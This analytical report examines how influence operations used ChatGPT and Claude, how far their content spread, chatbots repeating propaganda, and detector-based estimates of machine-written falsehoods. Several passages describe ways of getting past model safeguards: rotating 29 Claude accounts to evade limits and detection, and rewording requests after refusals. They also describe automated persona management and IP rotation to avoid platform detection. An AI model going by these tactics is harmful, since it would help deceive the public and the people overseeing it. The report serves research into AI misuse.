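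Some operators use the identities of real people and institutions. One of the accounts at the Iranian institutions wrote messages as a spokesman for the Revolutionary Guards, and attributed false claims to American research organisations such as RAND and Brookings. Another user, whom Anthropic linked with high confidence to officials of the United Arab Emirates, set up a front organisation that copied the identity of a real Swiss one, and used it to publish human rights reports. The user also had Claude write testimony about the war in Sudan for two named people to give at the United Nations Human Rights Council, and told it not to mention the Emirates in either speech.

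It is unclear whether anyone gave those speeches. Anthropic's overview of trends refers to testimony "delivered in a live UN Human Rights Council session", but the case study says the company cannot confirm that any of the testimony reached its audience. The case study is safer to rely on because it describes the evidence in detail.

### Reports, contracts and plans

Influence operations use language models for a surprising amount of internal work. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, describes a Russian operation whose users mostly had ChatGPT write reports for an unidentified superior. In most cases, OpenAI did not see them create any campaign material with it. The operation ran a fake research centre in Latin America, whose local employees apparently did not know they were working for Russians. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it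 disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that much of what the centre published seems to have been those employees' own research. ChatGPT did help with some deceptive material, including fake leaked documents.

The Chinese user who tried to plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi also had ChatGPT edit status reports. The people behind Sneer Review had ChatGPT write a performance review describing how they had built and maintained their accounts. OpenAI found that this description closely matched what the accounts had done on social media. Comm&Sense used ChatGPT to write sales pitches offering its covert campaign to clients.

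The most complete example of an influence operation using a chatbot for management comes from the Central African Republic. A Russian speaker in the capital, Bangui, used Claude to help run Radio Lengo Songo. According to the investigative project All Eyes on Wagner, the Russian mercenary group Wagner had founded and funded the station. Claude wrote scripts and posts for it, as well as employment contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia. It also drew up a scoring system for the staff's articles and a three-strikes dismissal procedure, then recommended whom to keep. When Claude pointed out that the scores depended partly on politics, the user kept the criteria but gave them neutral names. Claude refused a request to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them.

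The Iranian users were mostly planners. One worked for the Islamic Culture and Communications Organization, part of the culture ministry, and had Claude prepare a nine-part programme of foreign influence and complete plans for the funeral of Iran's supreme leader. A second ran a "cognitive warfare" command room at a seminary in Mashhad, where dozens of activists rewrote the security services' announcements to make them seem to come from unconnected people. The third worked for an institute called the Bina Cultural Observatory. Together they produced operating manuals, systems of fake personas, schedules for spreading posts, and databases of people to target. They worked in six languages and planned to expand to 20.

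A model that also drafts contracts, plans and reports can save on staff in other parts of the budget, which changes the cost calculation somewhat. Anthropic's investigators, who saw the Iranian documents, estimate that the work would otherwise have required a fully staffed office, but they do not say how many hours it took with or without Claude. Some of the paperwork may have had little value, since a manual helps only if somebody follows it, and a well-written report can make a failing campaign look successful to the person paying for it.

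Operators also use chatbots for research, with modest results. A Chinese network that OpenAI called "Nine—emdash Line" asked for lists of small forums and of common Tibetan names. OpenAI found that the answers were similar to those from an ordinary search engine.

### Software for running accounts

Accounts often cost more than text, so software that helps to create and maintain them may be more valuable to an operator than more comments. In 2024, the people behind Bad Grammar, the second Russian operation in OpenAI's first report, used ChatGPT to debug a program that posted on Telegram. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a team, probably at a private Chinese technology company working for provincial governments, that asked ChatGPT for code to log in to several social networks automatically and manage interactions there. The team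 also used ChatGPT to edit reports on how to keep Facebook from noticing that the team's accounts were connected.

By then, one company had built a commercial platform with a model's help. Anthropic linked the platform to BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a technology company in Istanbul, which presented it as a defence against disinformation. The platform controlled about 1,000 fake accounts on X. It made each account behave like a real person's for a while before using it, and regularly changed the account's internet address to avoid detection. Users could set how many artificial views each target should get from a control panel. One request was for a million views on the account of Malaysia's prime minister.

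The company used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to build the control panels. It also loaded census data and millions of voter records so that clients could choose messages about race, religion and royalty for each of Malaysia's 222 constituencies. A fake news site, Malaysia Pulse, rewrote articles by Malaysian journalists and republished Russian and Chinese state media without naming its sources. The operators produced fake intelligence files on an opposition politician and civil-society groups. Claude refused at several points and identified one of these files as political defamation, but the operators softened their wording and continued.

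The platform's makers advertised it as "military-grade". They tried to win a contract from Malaysia's communications regulator, apparently without success. The operators' own control panel recorded millions of views and likes for one senior official, but Anthropic could not verify those figures.

One person with much simpler tools could automate nearly all the work of an influence operation. In the Gaibandha district of Bangladesh, a supporter of the Awami League, which lost power after the 2024 uprising, wrote a program called "fake_news_3.py". Each time it ran, it had Claude write 15 headlines, three detailed false stories and 15 image descriptions in Bengali. The user then presumably gave the descriptions to an image generator, because Claude could not make pictures. Other software turned the stories into videos and scheduled them for YouTube. The user rotated through 29 Claude accounts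 to get around usage limits and avoid detection.

Anthropic counted at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories, the equivalent of about 100 runs of the program. The stories and headlines accused the party's opponents of being foreign agents or of wanting Taliban-style rule. The videos were for rural viewers who had trouble reading, and the user wrote that "no one knows the news is fake". One person could hardly have written and illustrated all this without a model, so the operation might well have been much smaller or not have existed. Anthropic found matching videos on several channels but could not identify which channels had published the whole output. It found no evidence that the party directed or paid for the operation.

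### Deciding when accounts act

In most of these cases, people decided what to post and where, even when software handled the posting. The operation that Anthropic exposed in 2025 left many of those decisions to Claude. A commercial operator ran more than 100 fake accounts on X and Facebook for clients in several countries. Each account had a persona with its own political views. When a real user posted something, Claude decided whether a persona should like, share, comment on or ignore the post. Claude also wrote the comments, in the right language and in keeping with the persona's views.

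This solves a problem for someone who runs many accounts, because a platform can easily spot accounts that all post the same message at the same time. Accounts that react differently to different posts look more like real people, but a human team would need a lot of time to choose each reaction. The personas mostly promoted moderate political views and tried to build a presence over time instead of going viral. Anthropic reports that they engaged with tens of thousands of real accounts. That figure counts the people whom the fake accounts approached and doesn't show how many of them paid attention.

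OpenAI later connected this operation to an operator it had caught in 2024 and called "A2Z". This is some of the best evidence that operators move between companies' models, although OpenAI does not say whether this one turned to Claude because OpenAI had banned it or was already using both. Because of this overlap, adding up the companies' cases would count some operators twice.

A network linked to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an opposition movement in exile, copied a real activist's Telegram account and had Claude read about 8,400 of his posts to learn his style. Claude then held live political conversations with the activist's contacts, who, as far as Anthropic knows, did not realise that they were talking to an AI-assisted account. The network analysed almost 52,000 archived messages from these conversations and compiled psychological profiles of dozens of people in Iran.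 It also sent an invented news item to more than 30 contacts at once.

At least one operation has used the live, one-on-one persuasion that Goldstein and colleagues had foreseen, with the added advantage of a familiar name. It is not known whether the conversations changed anyone's mind. The network also recorded details such as the city, occupation and arrest history of the people in Iran, and these profiles may have been more dangerous to them than the persuasion.

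### How far to trust the companies' reports

These cases are good evidence that operators use models in these ways, especially when investigators matched a model's output to published posts, but much weaker evidence of how common each use is. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic says what share of influence operations it thinks it has found, and each company can search only the use of its own models on its own servers. Anthropic also warns that its 2026 cases are the most notable ones and "aren't typical misuse". Operators who only want dull comments may therefore be more common than the reports suggest, and those who have a model manage a thousand accounts may be rarer.

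The cases also overrepresent careless people. Someone who tells Claude which Iranian ministry they work for is easier to identify than someone who only asks for translations. This may be one reason internal reports feature so prominently, since investigators can learn about the whole operation from an uploaded status report but very little from a request for ten comments about electricity prices.

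Growth in the number of published cases is just as hard to interpret. More operators may be using the models, but the companies may also have hired more investigators, built better tools or decided to publish more. In 2024, OpenAI reported that its AI tools had cut some investigations from weeks or months to days.

The companies also have an interest in showing that their models are powerful and that their safeguards work. Anthropic says that it stopped the French network early, before it could build a real audience, but the network's failure to find readers probably had more to do with its content or distribution than with the ban. The network opened most of its fake accounts in June and July 2025, and the report covers accounts that Anthropic acted against from December onwards, so the network had at least four months and thousands of articles in which to attract readers.

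OpenAI had a more direct interest in the findings of its June 2026 report. One of the two Chinese campaigns it described argued that AI data centres, which OpenAI depends on, were raising Americans' electricity bills. The other criticised American technology policy, and OpenAI connected it to X accounts that falsely claimed hackers had stolen ChatGPT users' data. The evidence for the campaigns' own posts is fairly strong, since OpenAI matched them to text from its models. The link to the X accounts is weaker, because none of them appeared to have posted text from OpenAI's models, and OpenAI relied on signs such as when the accounts were created and how they shared each other's posts. OpenAI acknowledges in the report that the concern about electricity prices is legitimate and that hardly anyone engaged with the campaigns.

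The two companies describe the overall effect of their models differently. Nimmo called it "new tools to do the same old job" in WPTV's *Evolution not revolution*, about OpenAI's cases up to October 2025. Anthropic wrote a year later that Claude had let operators with few resources work on a much larger scale than they could have managed alone. Both descriptions can be true, since an operator can do the same old job on a larger scale, and the models improved in the meantime. Wack and colleagues measured what DC Weekly produced before and after it adopted a model, but neither company made such a comparison.

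The biggest gap in the evidence concerns the use of open-weight models. The Chinese programme behind the Takaichi campaign emphasised Chinese open-weight models. The two campaigns of June 2026 nevertheless used ChatGPT to criticise American AI, which OpenAI called ironic and could not explain. If they had used Chinese open-weight models instead, OpenAI would have had no prompts to match with their posts.

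## How generated text reaches an audience, and how often it does not

The AI companies' investigators also try to find out how many people saw what the operators published, and usually very few did. Ben Nimmo of OpenAI expected this when the company released its first report on influence operations. He said in an interview that AI gives operators more text and better translations but doesn't help with their main problem, which is distribution (Michigan Public, 2024).

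An operator can distribute text by building up fake accounts, using accounts that already have followers, buying advertisements, or getting a real publication to print it. Chatbots are a newer route, because people now ask them about the news and their answers may repeat what an operator has put online.

### The Breakout Scale

OpenAI rates how far an operation has spread on the Breakout Scale, which Nimmo introduced in 2020 in Brookings' *The Breakout Scale*. It has six categories:

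- **Category 1:** the content stays within one community on one platform.
- **Category 2:** it spreads within one community on several platforms, or to several communities on one platform.
- **Category 3:** it reaches several communities on several platforms.
- **Category 4:** mainstream media pick it up.
- **Category 5:** a politician, celebrity or other prominent person takes it up.
- **Category 6:** it leads to a change of policy or some other concrete action, or it includes a call for violence.

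Analysts can apply the Breakout Scale as soon as they find an operation, using only what is publicly visible. Brookings' *Ben Nimmo on influence operations and the Breakout Scale* points out that they do not have to measure whether the targets behaved any differently. This makes the scale practical, because investigators rarely know what an audience believed beforehand. But it also means that a high rating is not evidence that anyone changed their mind. A politician who repeats a false story may convince nobody, or only people who already agreed.

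The scale also doesn't measure audience size. An operation can reach Category 4 through an article on a regional news site that hardly anyone reads, or stay in Category 2 even if a million people see one of its posts on X. A call for violence qualifies for Category 6 even if it reaches no one.

*Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the scale suits operations that try to go viral but has limits for others. The network that used Claude to talk privately with an Iranian activist's contacts would score near the bottom, even if it had persuaded all of them.

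### Seven tweets from one prompt

The most informative case about distribution is "Fish Food", which OpenAI published in February 2026. It concerned Rybar, a Russian network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. ChatGPT users linked to Rybar generated posts in Russian, English and Spanish, some of which appeared under Rybar's name. The main user also asked ChatGPT for batches of English comments, which appeared on X and Telegram accounts that had no declared connection to Rybar. OpenAI could not establish how the comments reached those accounts.

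The user once had ChatGPT write seven tweets from a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on six different X accounts. The most viewed had more than 150,000 views and came from an account with more than 600,000 followers. The least viewed had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers.

OpenAI concluded that follower counts were more likely to have determined the tweets' views than AI authorship. ChatGPT wrote all six tweets, so AI authorship can't explain why one had over 2,600 times as many views as another. The comparison shows that text from the same model, prompt and user can reach a large audience or almost none.

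Follower counts plausibly explain some of the difference in views, but not all of it. The larger account had about 725 times as many followers as the smaller one, but its tweet also got more views per follower, with one view for every four followers against one for every 15. For example, someone influential may have shared the popular tweet, or the operators may have given their best text to their biggest account. The follower counts also date from 26 January 2026, not from the day of posting. These influences cannot be separated because there are only six tweets and they were not randomly assigned to accounts.

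The comparison also cannot show whether people would have written more successful tweets, because it includes no tweets written by people. Some of the same accounts apparently also posted text that did not come from OpenAI's models. Investigators could get closer to an answer by comparing the two kinds of post within each of these accounts, which would hold the followers roughly constant. However, some of the other posts might have come from another company's model.

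A view on X means only that the post appeared on a screen. The same person can be counted several times and may not have read the post.

Gaining 600,000 followers matters more to an operator than producing a tweet, and Rybar seems to have treated distribution as a service it could sell. One user had ChatGPT translate a list of services for clients, which included management of X and Telegram accounts, paid articles in French-language media and a network of amplifiers. The same user worked on proposals for political campaigns in Africa, one of which involved local agents and large public events. The most ambitious proposal had an estimated budget of up to $600,000 a year, of which the text would have been a tiny part. OpenAI found no sign of these campaigns on the ground.

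OpenAI put Fish Food at the top of Category 3. Its content was widespread on social media, but OpenAI did not see mainstream outlets repeat it.

### Accounts without an audience

Most operators do not have an existing audience like Rybar's. The two Chinese campaigns that OpenAI described in June 2026 relied on X accounts that were probably fake, and most of their posts drew little or no reaction. The campaign about data centres used hashtags that few people were likely to be following, such as #capacityauction. OpenAI examined a set of accounts that quoted one post and found that all of them were created in late 2025 and had few or no followers. X had apparently suspended them all on its own initiative.

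OpenAI rated the campaign about technology and tariffs Category 1. It gave the campaign about data centres no separate rating but found no meaningful spread beyond the operation's own activity.

The people behind the data-centre campaign knew they needed an audience. A report they had ChatGPT work on recommended building up Facebook accounts with posts about daily life, then mixing ordinary posts with paid advertisements and testing which topics worked. They also posed as Chinese immigrants in the United States and wrote messages encouraging a YouTuber, a former Chinese police officer, to talk about the failures of American policy. If the YouTuber had agreed, the operation would have reached real subscribers without needing followers of its own.

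An operation can also be very active while its accounts mostly respond to one another. In a campaign that OpenAI called "Trolling Stone", users in several countries defended Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader under arrest in Argentina. They ran six Facebook pages that posed as Argentine news outlets, and one set of instructions required each fake account to post 20 times a day. Most of the comments were replies to the operation's own articles. The pages typically had a few hundred followers, and a typical post received fewer than ten reactions.

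The main exception was a set of complaints under posts by the Argentine edition of *Rolling Stone*, which had published an unflattering article about Rudnev. Real people saw these comments, but they had come to read about music, and one puzzled user replied "eh????".

### Articles in real publications

Trolling Stone nevertheless received a rating at the low end of Category 4, higher than Fish Food's, because regional news sites in Argentina appear to have published some of its articles. OpenAI could not confirm how the sites came to accept them. Rybar had far more followers, so the order of the ratings reflects the type of outlet rather than the number of readers.

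"No Bell", another case from OpenAI's February report, shows the same contrast within one operation. A ChatGPT user, probably in Russia, wrote social media posts and long articles about African politics. The user said that one article, which proposed Angola's president for the Nobel Peace Prize, was meant to antagonise Donald Trump's team. One of the operation's Facebook pages had about 3,000 followers, and three new ones had almost none. The articles did better, with news sites in several African countries publishing them, many under the name of "Dr Manuel Godsin", who supposedly had a doctorate from the University of Bergen.

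Godsin almost certainly does not exist. OpenAI found no trace of him in Norwegian research databases, and his photograph matched an old profile picture of a law student in St Petersburg. His name appeared on 53 articles, though ChatGPT may not have written all of them. At least one ran in South Africa's *Sunday Independent*.

Some of the editors do not seem to have read carefully. One article appeared on a Ghanaian website with its dashes deleted, presumably to hide that a machine had written it, which left one sentence garbled. Articles therefore did not always have to be fluent to get published, and weak editorial review may have helped as much as a good model.

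In October 2026, OpenAI exposed an Iranian operation that it called "Bogus Bylines." Its users had ChatGPT polish long articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran, write letters offering the articles to editors, and write batches of social media comments. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI rated the articles Category 4 and the comments, which got little reaction, Category 2.

Almost 100 articles by the seven invented authors appeared in roughly a dozen outlets between July 2025 and October 2026. Antoniuk reports that one outlet had nearly 2 million Facebook followers. The Middle East Monitor, based in Britain, published at least 21 articles by four of the authors, according to an NBC News count cited in NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026).

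Nobody has published figures for how many people opened these articles, though, and an outlet's follower count does not measure an article's readership. "Published" can also mean very different things. One of the invented authors wrote for the community section of Daily Kos, an American progressive site, where anyone can sign up and staff do not review posts in advance, so publishing there is more like posting on social media than having an article accepted by an editor.

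OpenAI has now exposed 30 covert influence operations, and it says that those that get their content into real media tend to reach further than those that depend on fake accounts. If "further" means a higher rating, this is partly true by definition, because Category 4 requires publication in mainstream media. An independent test would compare readers per article with views per post. A planted article might easily reach fewer people than a tweet from an account with 600,000 followers, but it would probably reach more than a tweet from an account with 827 followers, which is the more usual alternative. Readers may also trust a publication they know more than a stranger's post, and view counts don't measure that.

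### False institutions

An operator can also set up its own institution and hope that people treat it as an authority. OpenAI exposed one, the International Burke Institute, in August 2026, partly because of its copied articles and borrowed experts. The institute claimed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among those experts. Its social media posts usually got few views, and its official accounts had few subscribers. Telegram channels connected to the operation had larger audiences, with 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI rated the operation at the lower end of Category 3.

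OpenAI argued that the institute mattered more for what its operators had built and might later have expanded than for its audience. That is possible, but the institute's website dated from February 2025, so it had already had about a year and a half to attract readers.

"Dark Clark", which OpenAI exposed together with Bogus Bylines, is the widest-reaching operation the company has reported. Its Russian operators tried to get real people to do things that journalists would then cover. By their own account, they emailed Peruvian schools in May 2026 in the name of Lima's regional education authority. The emails told the schools to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews.

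*OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin's Network* (Lautman, 2026) describes reports in which Dark Clark's operators said some schools had sent back photographs as requested. A Peruvian news outlet covered one such event. A Polish report on it then led a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament to suggest barring people who professed support for Bandera from entering the country. According to NPR, this public response made Dark Clark the furthest-reaching operation OpenAI had come across, and the first it had placed in Category 5.

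This chain of events is better documented than most because the press coverage and the politician's reaction are public. The operators' other claims are less reliable, since OpenAI found that they had taken credit for events they had nothing to do with. They also claimed credit for a false story that Argentina's president had bought Cartier collars for his dogs, which investigators had previously linked to a Russian network called Politology. OpenAI could not tell whether the operators and Politology were the same organisation, so this claim may have been true.

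The rating depends on one politician's reaction to a subject that Poles and Ukrainians had argued about for decades, so the operators did not have to create the hostility. It is quite possible that the politician would have made a similar proposal without the operation.

Dark Clark's fake research centre, the Social Research Center, claimed to study relations between India and Latin America. Lautman reports that a fictitious "Mia Clark" hired and paid its unwitting researchers, and that the centre published more than 60 articles.

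### How much of the reach AI explains

The operations differ in both how they used ChatGPT and how far they spread:

| Operation | Main use of ChatGPT | Where the content appeared | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology and tariffs | Comments and cartoons | X accounts, probably fake | 1 |
| Bogus Bylines (comments) | Comments in English and Persian | Social media | 2 |
| Burke Institute | Promotional posts | Social media and Telegram channels | Low 3 |
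| Fish Food | Posts and comments | Rybar's channels and other accounts, some very large | High 3 |
| Trolling Stone | Articles, translations and comments | Small Facebook pages and Argentine news sites | Low 4 |
| No Bell | Articles and posts | African news sites and small Facebook pages | Low 4 |
| Bogus Bylines (articles) | Polished articles and letters to editors | About a dozen online outlets | 4 |
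| Dark Clark | Internal reports | Peruvian and Polish media | 5 |

The highest-rated operation used ChatGPT mainly for paperwork, while the lowest-rated one used it mainly to write content. Eight ratings chosen from OpenAI's cases can't establish a general rule, but they don't support the idea that more machine-written text helps an operation reach more people.

AI probably explains little of Dark Clark's reach. The hoax in Peru needed a convincing email in official Spanish, which a competent translator could have written in an afternoon. It worked because schools obey education authorities and newspapers tend to cover controversies. The main argument for a larger role is that some of the fake documents and audio scripts ChatGPT produced circulated online, and Antoniuk reports that at least some of the operation's false claims spread widely enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials.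 The operators may also have used the time they saved on reports to run more hoaxes, though nobody has shown that they did.

Russian operators had used the same methods before they had capable language models. In 2016 they placed articles by an invented author on several independent news sites, and in 2020 they recruited freelance journalists who did not know whom they were writing for. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* gives both examples. OpenAI compared the Social Research Center with the 2020 operation, and said that Dark Clark and Bogus Bylines "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age".

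AI more plausibly accounts for part of the reach in Bogus Bylines, because readers saw the text that ChatGPT had improved. Darren Linvill, co-director of Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub, told NPR that the text sounded authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish, and that an Iranian operation would have found this much harder a few years ago.

The model gave the operators good English without the cost and risk of hiring someone who writes it. They did not need it for volume, since a single freelance journalist could write a hundred articles in 15 months, or one or two a week. How much the better English mattered depends on how many of the articles editors would have accepted in the operators' own English, and on how many they rejected anyway. Neither figure is public. The garbled article in Ghana suggests that editors sometimes accepted poor English.

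On this evidence, a language model helps text reach an audience most when the text has to get past someone who judges it, such as an editor, and much less when the account posting it has no followers.

### Chatbots that repeat propaganda

Chatbots, like editors, can pass on an operator's text. A chatbot can pick up a false claim from its training data or from a web search it runs while answering a question. Training takes place well before a model's release, so breaking news can usually reach a chatbot only through search.

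Much of the debate concerns the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin sources in many languages. The American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, estimated that the network was publishing at least 3.6 million articles a year. Hardly anyone visits the sites, so researchers suspected that the network was repeating the material to influence what language models learned, a tactic they called "LLM grooming".

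In March 2025, NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the network had spread. It asked about each story with a neutral question, a question that assumed the story was true, and a request of the kind a propagandist might make. The chatbots repeated the false stories in about 33% of their answers, and seven chatbots cited articles from the network as sources. NewsGuard presented this as evidence that the network's flooding had worked.

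Maxim Alyukov and three colleagues reached a very different result later that year in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*. They asked four chatbots questions related to the network's claims. Only 5% of the answers repeated disinformation, and 8% referred to the network's sites, mostly with a warning that the source was unverified or disputed. The references tended to appear on subjects that reliable outlets had hardly covered, so Alyukov and colleagues attributed them to "data voids", gaps in reliable information where a search finds little else.

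NewsGuard's percentage is an average over three types of prompt. Two of them pushed the chatbot towards the falsehood, including one that tested whether it would write propaganda on request, which it might do without exposure to any Pravda article. The average is therefore a poor guide to how often an ordinary person who asks a question would be given the falsehood. The lower percentage is probably a better guide, although it comes from a small study of a few chatbots and a handful of topics.

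Neither audit shows that the network changed what the models had learned. A link to a Pravda article is evidence that the chatbot found the page through a search, which can happen regardless of how many copies of the story exist. Testing for grooming would require asking the same questions with web search switched off, and ideally comparing models trained with and without the network's articles.

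Data voids explain the published results better, but the network can still do harm. An operator who publishes millions of articles on a very wide range of subjects is more likely to have one that matches an obscure question. The network's owners could benefit from these voids whether or not they had chatbots in mind.

### The false video about James Talarico

On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting in the midterm elections began in Texas, a video that was probably AI-generated falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate, of misconduct. It had more than 850,000 views in its first day, before X suspended the account that posted it. The social network analysis company Graphika and other researchers linked the video to Storm-1516, a Russian group with a long record of fake whistleblower videos. The group had made a similar accusation against Tim Walz, the governor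 of Minnesota, in the previous election cycle.

The next morning, NewsGuard asked chatbots whether anyone had accused Talarico of sexual abuse. Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the false claim, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. So did Google's AI Overview, the summary above search results, which cited sources that did not mention the matter. Both companies had announced election safeguards in September.

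The timing fits the data-void explanation. A day after the video appeared, searches still had no authoritative rebuttal to find, and no network of websites built up over years was needed. Jessica Brandt, who wrote the Council's analysis, also doubts that Storm-1516 was targeting chatbots and thinks it may have benefited from them only by accident. Search engines had the same weakness in the previous decade, when they returned Kremlin propaganda on subjects with little other coverage.

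A chatbot may still do more damage than a search engine in this situation, because a confident answer can hide how little evidence there is. With search results, people can see that the only source for a claim is an unknown account. Brandt suggests that chatbots should tell users when they find little information or when it is poorly sourced. That would help with false stories of this kind, but it would also produce some unnecessary warnings about true stories that have only just broken.

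Brandt goes further and argues that chatbots helped the claim reach a much broader audience than any social media post could. The published evidence does not support that comparison. The video's 850,000 views were counted, but NewsGuard tested only how the chatbots answered questions about an accusation and did not measure how many voters asked. People who asked had probably already heard of the accusation, so the chatbots may have confirmed the story for many of them without introducing it to many new people. Google and Microsoft could count the users who received those answers, but neither responded to NewsGuard's requests for comment.

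## How much false content online is machine-generated

Researchers have tried to measure directly how much false content online is machine-generated, since the operations that investigators uncover can't be used to work this out. Their estimates range from about 1% to 24%, mostly because they counted different things. Studies of text found that machines wrote a few per cent of the false content in 2023 and 2024, while studies of images and video found much higher shares.

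To estimate the percentage of false content that is machine-generated, researchers need a count of the machine-made items, a denominator (all the items they looked at) and a way to recognise which items machines made. The denominator is easy to overlook. Machines could have made 24% of the false videos on a platform but only 6% of all its videos. For text, recognition is the hardest part, because a fluent paragraph usually lacks the visible faults that a fake photograph may have.

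### How a detector's errors distort the result

Researchers who study text mostly use detectors, which are classifiers that estimate whether a machine wrote a text. A detector's sensitivity is the share of machine-written texts that it flags, and its specificity is the share of human texts that it correctly leaves alone. If p is the true share of machine-written text, the detector flags

flagged share = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity).

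The first term is the machine text it catches, and the second is the human text it flags by mistake. Solving for p gives the correction:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Suppose a detector with 80% sensitivity flags 8% of a set of posts. If its specificity is 97%, the true machine-generated share is 6.5%. If its specificity is 93%, the true share is only 1.4%, because the detector would flag 7% of the posts even if people had written all of them. Sensitivity matters less here, since lowering it from 80% to 60% with specificity at 97% raises the estimated share only from 6.5% to 8.8%.

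When machine text is rare, a detector that mislabels 7% of human text is nearly useless for measuring how common machine text is. Researchers also have to estimate the detector's error rates for human and machine text using texts of known origin, and real posts may be harder or easier to classify.

### Fact-checked posts before and after ChatGPT

*Beyond Speculation* (Macko, Anantha Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct study of false text. Its main dataset, MultiClaim, contains multilingual social media posts that match claims professional fact-checkers have examined. It runs to March 2024 and has about 25,000 posts for each year from 2021 to 2023.

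The researchers trained two detectors on different data and counted a post as machine-written only if one detector gave that a probability of 1.0 and the other gave it a probability above zero. They ignored one detector's results in Arabic, German, Italian and Russian, where it had wrongly flagged more than 10% of human texts.

The detectors flagged 0.93% of the posts from 2021, before ChatGPT was released. They flagged 1.85% of the posts from 2023, or roughly 460 out of 25,000, and 2.15% of those from the first months of 2024.

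Macko and colleagues conclude that machines wrote or modified at least 1.7% of the 2023 posts. They multiplied the share of posts flagged by their detectors, 1.85%, by 93%, the lowest precision in their tests (precision is the share of flagged texts that a machine wrote). But precision depends on how common machine text is, and machine text made up between half and nine-tenths of their test sets. Among posts written mostly by people, a much larger share of the same detectors' flags would be wrong.

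On the test set most like MultiClaim, which consisted of social media posts, the detectors caught 49.9% of machine-written texts and wrongly flagged 1.08% of human ones. Correcting for those error rates gives a true share of 1.6% for 2023, or about 160 machine-written posts out of 10,000. The detectors would catch 80 of these and wrongly flag 106 human posts, so fewer than half of the flags would be right. The corrected share is close to 1.7% only because the machine-written posts that the detectors missed roughly balance the human posts they flagged.

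For 2021, the same correction gives an impossible share, slightly below zero, so the real false-positive rate must have been a little lower than in the test. The other test sets give different corrections, and two had false-positive rates of about 5%, which is more than the total share flagged in MultiClaim.

The rise between the two years is more reliable than either year's figure. If the detectors erred at the same rates in both years, the false positives cancel out, and the true share rose by 0.92 points divided by (sensitivity + specificity − 1). The five test sets give increases of 1.0 to 1.9 percentage points. Machine-written text in fact-checked posts therefore grew after ChatGPT, but from almost nothing to perhaps one post in 50 or 100.

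Macko and colleagues also give a much wider range, 1.5% to 15%, based on the detectors' average scores. The upper figure is not credible, because the scores of the detector behind it can't be read as ordinary probabilities. It gave posts from 2021, when few people had access to a capable model, an average probability of 0.27 of being machine-written.

The share also varied by language, reaching 4.7% in Polish and 4.2% in French. The researchers interpret this as a sign that misuse targets particular languages. More detector mistakes in those languages could also explain it, since the researchers kept any detector with a false-positive rate of up to 10%.

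In three other datasets, the results were similar:

- **News about American elections (April to October 2023):** the detectors flagged 3.27% of the fake articles and 2.61% of the real ones.
- **Facebook posts about the war in Gaza (October 2023 to January 2024):** they flagged 3.16% overall, more than 10% in French, and under 0.5% in Hebrew, Hindi and Arabic.
- **Posts on X about the 2024 American election:** the flagged share rose from 0.44% in January to 2.39% in the first six days of November.

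The rise on X is the largest in the study. If every flag in January was a mistake and the detectors again caught half of the machine-written posts, the true share just before the election was about 4%. But these were posts about the election in general, and most of them may have been true or simply opinions.

The comparison between fake and real articles shows that machine-generated text was hardly particular to the fake ones. Macko and colleagues say their results do not indicate that people use language models much more for disinformation than for legitimate purposes. A person may also have written the falsehood in a flagged post and used a model only to translate or tidy the text.

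### Machine-written articles on news sites

For *Machine-Made Media* (2023), Hanley and Durumeric collected 15.46 million English articles from 3,074 news sites between January 2022 and May 2023. Other researchers and rating services had labelled 1,059 of the sites unreliable and 2,015 reliable.

The researchers trained a detector on the output of 19 models, including text that other software had reworded to disguise it. They then raised the detector's threshold until it wrongly flagged only 1% of 10,000 human articles from 2015, which also made it miss more machine-written text. At that threshold, it caught 97% of the machine-written articles in their main tests but only 64% of human articles that ChatGPT had rewritten. DC Weekly and many other propaganda sites rewrite articles this way, so the 64% figure may be more relevant.

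The share of articles flagged as machine-written rose from 0.39% to 2.22% on the average unreliable site and from 0.88% to 1.39% on the average reliable site. Hanley and Durumeric describe the first change as a 474% increase, which sounds dramatic because the starting share was so small. That starting share was also below the detector's 1% error rate in the test, so most or all of the early flags may have been mistakes. If they all were, and the detector caught between 64% and 97% of machine-written articles, machines wrote about 2% to 3% of the articles on unreliable sites by May 2023.

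Reliable sites probably started higher because some newsrooms had automated routine stories for years. Bloomberg was using software to help with almost a third of its articles by 2019, and the Associated Press used it for subjects such as minor league baseball. OpenSecrets, which publishes data on American campaign finance, had the highest flagged share in January 2022, at 42.5%. Some of those pages may have come from templates, or the detector may have mistaken formulaic human writing for machine writing.

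The increase was largest on sites with few readers. Among unreliable sites, the flagged share rose by 3.42 percentage points on those outside the ten million most popular websites, compared with 0.70 points on those in the top 10,000. An average across sites therefore overstates how much machine-written text people read.

The data end only five months after ChatGPT's release. The study also used existing lists of rated sites, so it could not include most sites that people set up later and filled with machine-written text from the start.

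### Counting content farms

NewsGuard looks for websites it calls AI content farms, which typically publish dozens of articles a day to earn advertising money. According to *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation*, by Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues, a site is listed if it publishes a substantial amount of machine-written content without much human oversight, looks like an ordinary news site, and does not clearly disclose its use of AI.

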